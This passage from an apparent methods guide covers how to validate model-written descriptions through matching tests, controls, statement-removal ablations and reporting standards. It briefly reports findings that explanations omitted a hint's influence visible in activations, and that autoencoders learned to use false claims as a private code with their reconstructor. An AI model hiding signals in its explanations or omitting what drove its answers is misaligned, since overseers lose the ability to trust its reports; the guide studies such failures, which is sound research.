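| 22% | 21% | 26% | The judges can't do the task, or the people are too alike |
| 60% | 21% | 33% | The test was too small to rule out a useful profile |

The friends' descriptions are the positive control. If judges fail with those too, the experimenter can repeat the control with random decoys. A rise to 60% would mean that the original decoys were too similar. If the score stays near 20%, the judges may lack the skill to match descriptions to people, or they may have too little evidence about each person.

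Judges can agree and still be wrong, as astrologers might if they shared a mistaken rule. To find out why, the experimenter can show them evidence about a different person. If they still choose the same profile, something about its wording attracts them. If their choices change, they are using the evidence but misreading it.

The upper limit of 26% comes from the earlier equivalence test with 200 trials. With 5 correct answers in 25 trials, the upper limit is about 33%, so the profiles could still be good enough for a developer who needs 30% of matches to be correct.

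Some positive controls test more than others. Denamganaï added a made-up word, "zorblax", to the true account and to the judge's evidence. The true account then beat 97.6% of the decoys, so the judge was evidently reading the explanations. But spotting a strange word is much easier than comparing claims. The near-perfect score with transcripts is a better control because it shows that the judge could do the actual task when given enough evidence. Ferrara's model trained to report alterations served the same purpose for reports of internal states.

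If friends' descriptions score 90% as a control, the test can detect a lot of information but may still miss a small amount. The experimenter can check this by adding a weaker control of known strength, such as a single true statement that fits half of all users. With five options, judges who use that statement perfectly should score about 39%. If the actual judges score 20%, which is chance, the test would probably miss a profile that contained so little information.

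A null result can also occur when information in the model doesn't reach the description. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion, and used a run without the hint to determine whether it had changed the answer. A simple classifier using Qwen's activations could distinguish cases where the hint changed the answer from cases where it didn't, with an AUROC of about 0.73. Yet none of the 465 explanations from that same point mentioned a hint, and judges did little better with them than with the wrong evidence.

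Bazzani and Mossing also found that extra training did not help explanations reveal a hint's influence. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against this as a general explanation, though the models and questions differed. The equivalent check for a user profile is to have a careful person write a description from the same conversations. If judges can match that description, the conversations contained the information and the chatbot missed it.

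### Removing one statement at a time

After a success, the experimenter can look for the statements responsible by removing them and scoring again. Suppose every profile in a test includes a statement about how the user asks for things and another about how the user regards their own work. Carla's are that she apologises before asking and that she plays down what she has done. These scores are invented, with chance at 20%:

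| Version of every profile | Correct |
|---|---|
| Complete | 60% |
| Without the statement about asking | 58% |
| Without the statement about work | 57% |
| Without either | 31% |
| Statement about asking replaced with another user's | 38% |

When two statements in a profile give judges much the same information, removing either one barely lowers the score. Removing both shows how much they contributed together. Replacing a statement with a false one lowers the score more than removing it, because the false one points judges towards somebody else. Replacement also keeps the profile's length similar. Each version needs new judges, since anyone who has seen the complete profile may remember it. Reliably detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes about 300 independent trials per version, so testing a few kinds of statement is better than testing every sentence.

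Researchers have done this with autoencoders, using reconstruction as the score. Zhang and Turner describe an earlier finding about three-paragraph explanations whose last paragraph covered the final word or fragment the model had read. Removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. An autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained on last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the success in reconstruction depended on one detail.

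In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Reconstruction clearly got worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, since the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so the general subject seems to have mattered far more than the specific facts. Dingeto also warns that changing more than the intended claim can make that claim look several times more important than it is.

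Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but that deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if reconstruction rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth. Both differences were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which supports their reading.

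A statement can even help the judge because the judge and the author share a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on invented stories in which every fact was known, and they came to use false claims as signals. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these false claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained useful. If the judge in a matching test is a model, the experimenter should therefore repeat the removals with human judges or a model from another family.

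Removing statements shows which ones judges relied on, but the experimenter still has to check whether those statements are true. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting statements that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and marking those claims as hypotheses until an independent test supports them. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final phase of training, but when they did so throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. A writer of user profiles trained only to avoid mistakes might likewise drift towards Barnum statements.

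### What to report

A reader needs the following to check a matching test:

- The claim under test, the score its supporters predicted, and any changes to the plan after the experimenter saw data.
- How the experimenter chose the subjects and decoys, and how alike they were.
- Who wrote, edited and judged the descriptions, including model versions, and exactly what each of them saw.
- The format, the numbers of subjects, judges and trials, the chance level, and the treatment of missing answers.
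- The score with an interval that allows for variation among both subjects and judges, and the rate of agreement between judges.
- The scores for the positive control, for evidence from the wrong subject, and for a description by an equally informed outsider.
- Which statements the score depended on, and how many of the statements were true.
- The materials and answers, or a way for another researcher to inspect them if they are private.
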